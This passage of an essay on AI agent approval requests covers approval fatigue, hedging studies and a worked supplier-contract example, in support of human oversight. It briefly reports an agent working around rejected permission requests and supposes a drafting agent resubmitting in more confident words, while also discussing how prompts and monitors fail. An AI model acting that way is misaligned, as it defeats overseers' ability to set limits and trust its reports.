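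The two tasks also differ in how much a person's doubt should change their response. Someone who thinks "yes" is 61% likely to be the right answer to a quiz question should still answer "yes", but the manager should not sign at 61%. Noticing a hedge and still agreeing with the AI can therefore be sensible in a quiz, but would be a serious mistake with an approval request.

Reversing the decision may take more than a hedge. The manager also needs to know that the threshold is 80%.

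### Approving out of habit

Coding agents send users many approval requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate is not a problem by itself.

More worryingly, in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% blocked a clearly dangerous command that appeared in a permission prompt partway through a coding session. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That kind of check would not have helped with the supplier, because it screens for harmful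 actions and the contract could look ordinary.

Other evidence suggests that people often approve actions they shouldn't, though less often than in Anthropic's test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent's task required, depending on how the system handled permissions. The prompts didn't cover the same actions in every system, so the range can't show which system made people more careful.

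People may approve because reviewing takes too long. Anthropic says prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Reading 200 prompts for 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, described giving up on reviewing agents' logs and changes because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. They still wanted a permanent record, which suggests they cared about oversight but couldn't keep up with it.

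Experienced users let Claude Code run without individual approvals more often than new users, who do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about Anthropic's usage data. The article mentions growing trust as one possible reason, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead. An approval log records the same click whether the cause is trust, habit or fatigue.

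Many prompts also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt told them too little (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Similarly, a manager who reads "I recommend signing the contract" can see the action but not the old certificate it depends on.

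People do reject some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This doesn't prove that they review plans better, because plans may give them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

Sending people only the doubtful cases can reduce the number of requests. In an example from Xia and colleagues, an assistant answers a question about a term in a supplier's contract, and a verifier decides whether to hold the answer for a human reviewer. If the verifier doesn't hold it, the assistant sends a qualified answer and logs the confidence behind it. This would save the reviewer time, but it is dangerous if qualifiers are stripped, because a verifier that receives only "the supplier is compliant" may not hold the answer for review.

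### Numbers, words and the position of the caveat

Numbers are more precise than words, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that even experts often misread numbers and that people tend to find words more natural. Using both seems sensible, especially since readers in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues understood probability words better with a range beside them. For the certificate, "about 60% likely (30 of 50 similar certificates were valid)" also shows where the number came from.

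More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, against 67% with no uncertainty information). People shown the diagram checked less, opening a link for 32% of questions and searching the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer from it, so they felt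 less need to look elsewhere.

That would be bad for the supplier contract, because a detailed diagram of the claim records might make the manager feel they had checked the certificate when the only useful check was to contact the registry.

It is harder to explain why a plain "I'm not sure, but" improved accuracy in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, while a score for the whole answer did not here. Both experiments adapted their questions from the same medical dataset. Kim and colleagues opened the response with the hedge instead of "Yes" or "No", so readers saw the doubt before the answer. The score was on a separate bar. Position may have mattered, as it seemed to for the AI monitors in Hu's experiments, but the displays also differed in content. The scores came from a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which would give readers little warning if the model was overconfident.

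Until an experiment varies only where the doubt appears, the safest choice is probably to put it at the top of the approval request and in the same sentence as the claim.

### Asking for a view first

Some designs ask people to answer before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't shape their first impression. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think before accepting a suggestion, can reduce overreliance on AI.

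Kim and colleagues did not expect people to know the answers to their medical questions, so they didn't ask for a first answer. The manager likewise has no information about whether the certificate is valid, so a guess would be worthless and could even make them reluctant to change their mind later.

But the manager can judge how much risk the company should take. The software could ask, "How likely must compliance be before you would sign?" and show the estimate only after the manager has answered. Someone who had entered 80% would find it harder to overlook an estimate of 60%. This proposal is untested, and it would be too slow for routine requests.

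Asking for the threshold once and applying it to every contract would be quicker, but rules people write in advance can be too permissive. In an early sample of 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, permission policies that people wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking them to approve actions as they came up (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). A threshold that suits a small order could also be far too low for a contract that might lose 40,000.

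### Can there be too many caveats?

One objection to preserving qualifiers is that people will refuse good requests. The results by Kim and colleagues support this concern, because hedges also made people less accurate when the AI was right. With first-person hedges, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on right answers and rose by 8.4 points on wrong ones. If a system added such hedges at random, they would improve overall accuracy only if more than 26% of its answers were wrong:

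3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) = 0.26

The figure is 43% for the general hedges. Hedging everything would therefore make people less accurate if the system was usually right.

This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In the supplier case, a bad approval costs 40,000 and a needless refusal costs 10,000 in lost gains. If the effects were the same for approvals, random first-person hedges would pay off once 8% of the claims were wrong:

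(3.0 × 10,000) / (3.0 × 10,000 + 8.4 × 40,000) = 0.08

Both percentages rest on rough estimates, so neither is a rule, but they show why the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. They also apply to the worst case, in which the hedges are unrelated to the evidence. A pipeline that preserved qualifiers would attach them to doubtful claims and leave them off confirmed ones.

The opposite objection is that people will ignore the caveats. This seems to be a real risk, given the testers who missed more dangerous commands as the prompts piled up and the practitioners who stopped reading logs. Adding every open question to every request would probably make it worse.

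### Showing only the doubts that matter

A request could avoid both problems by showing only the doubts that could change the decision. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.90, the earlier test for material unknowns still picks out the registry's answer and the certificate's coverage. It also picks out the possible newer certificate, because that could justify signing even if this one had expired. The request can leave out a 1% doubt about the supplier's address, which would not change the decision.

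The manager can combine the three questions that matter into one and ask the registry, "Does the supplier hold a current certificate that covers these parts?" The three questions therefore don't need separate warnings. The full records can stay behind a link for anyone who wants them.

The request should also state the main assumption behind the 60%, which is that this supplier is typical of the 50 earlier cases. A manager who has worked with the supplier for years may know better. With the analysis agent's other estimates unchanged, signing makes sense only if the certificate is at least 82% likely to be valid. The confidence interval from the 50 cases reaches only 73%, so chance variation in that sample is unlikely to change the decision, but good information about this supplier could.

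The evidence for this proposal is indirect. The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues gives no reason to think that finer detail makes people more accurate, and the one by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that extra text can make people more confident without improving their judgment. Neither experiment compared a request that showed every doubt with one that showed only the important ones.

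People may treat any claim without a warning as safe, though the results from Kim and colleagues show little sign of this. People agreed with plain answers 79.5% of the time when other answers had first-person hedges and 84.7% when others had general hedges, compared with 80.9% when no answers had hedges. But these figures come from separate statistical models, and the hedges were random, so people had little reason to infer anything from their absence.

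A more serious problem is that the filter relies on numbers that may be wrong. If an overconfident agent had given the certificate a 99% chance of being current, the filter might have hidden the unanswered registry query as unimportant. The request should therefore always show a failed or missing check on anything the company's rules require, whatever the estimated probability. The rules require the supplier to hold a current certificate, so the unanswered query would appear even if every number in the pipeline were wrong.

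### Two versions of the request

The stripped version is easy to read and gives the manager nothing to question:

> **Supplier contract: approval needed**
>
> The supplier meets our safety requirements. I recommend signing the contract.
>
> Options: approve, or reject.

The preserved version puts the doubt first:

> **Should we sign the supplier contract now or check the certificate first?**
>
> Nobody has confirmed that the supplier's safety certificate is valid. It is about 60% likely to be valid, because 30 of 50 similar certificates were. That assumes this supplier is typical of those 50 cases. Do you know of any reason why it isn't? Signing gains about 10,000 if the supplier meets our safety rules and loses about 40,000 if it doesn't, so signing now is justified only if the supplier is more than 80% likely to meet them. Our copy of the certificate dates from 12 March, and the registry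 did not answer on 5 October. We still need to ask whether the supplier holds a current certificate that covers these parts. The registry usually answers within two days, and waiting costs about 500 a day. You can send this back for a registry check, sign now, or refuse. The full record is comply-1.

The manager can tell that signing now is a bad bet without seeing the untested 0.61. Even if a valid certificate guaranteed compliance, signing would make sense only if a supplier without one still had a better than even chance of complying:

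0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80

The new version also has no recommendation, because the manager may have a good reason to sign anyway. For example, if losing this supplier would stop production, waiting could cost far more than 500 a day.

"Send back" has to do more than refuse the request. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had rejected several permission requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and they couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. In the supplier case, sending the request back should block the signature until software has logged a registry reply or a person has recorded another check. Otherwise the drafting agent could submit the same request later in more confident words.

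The preserved request is still much longer than the stripped one, and its length could have its own effects. A company should test it on the people who will use it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) has a useful design for this. In its study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions on agent requests, using one of four screens. Two screens contained identical facts, but one listed the agent's history chronologically and the other organised it around consequences, so comparing them separates the effect of the layout from the effect of the information.

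A test of the supplier request could do the same by comparing a version that puts the doubt at the top with one that puts the same words at the bottom. Like a test of the output checks, it should include suppliers with confirmed certificates. The company could then calculate the cost of each version, counting 40,000 for every bad approval and 10,000 for every good contract turned down.
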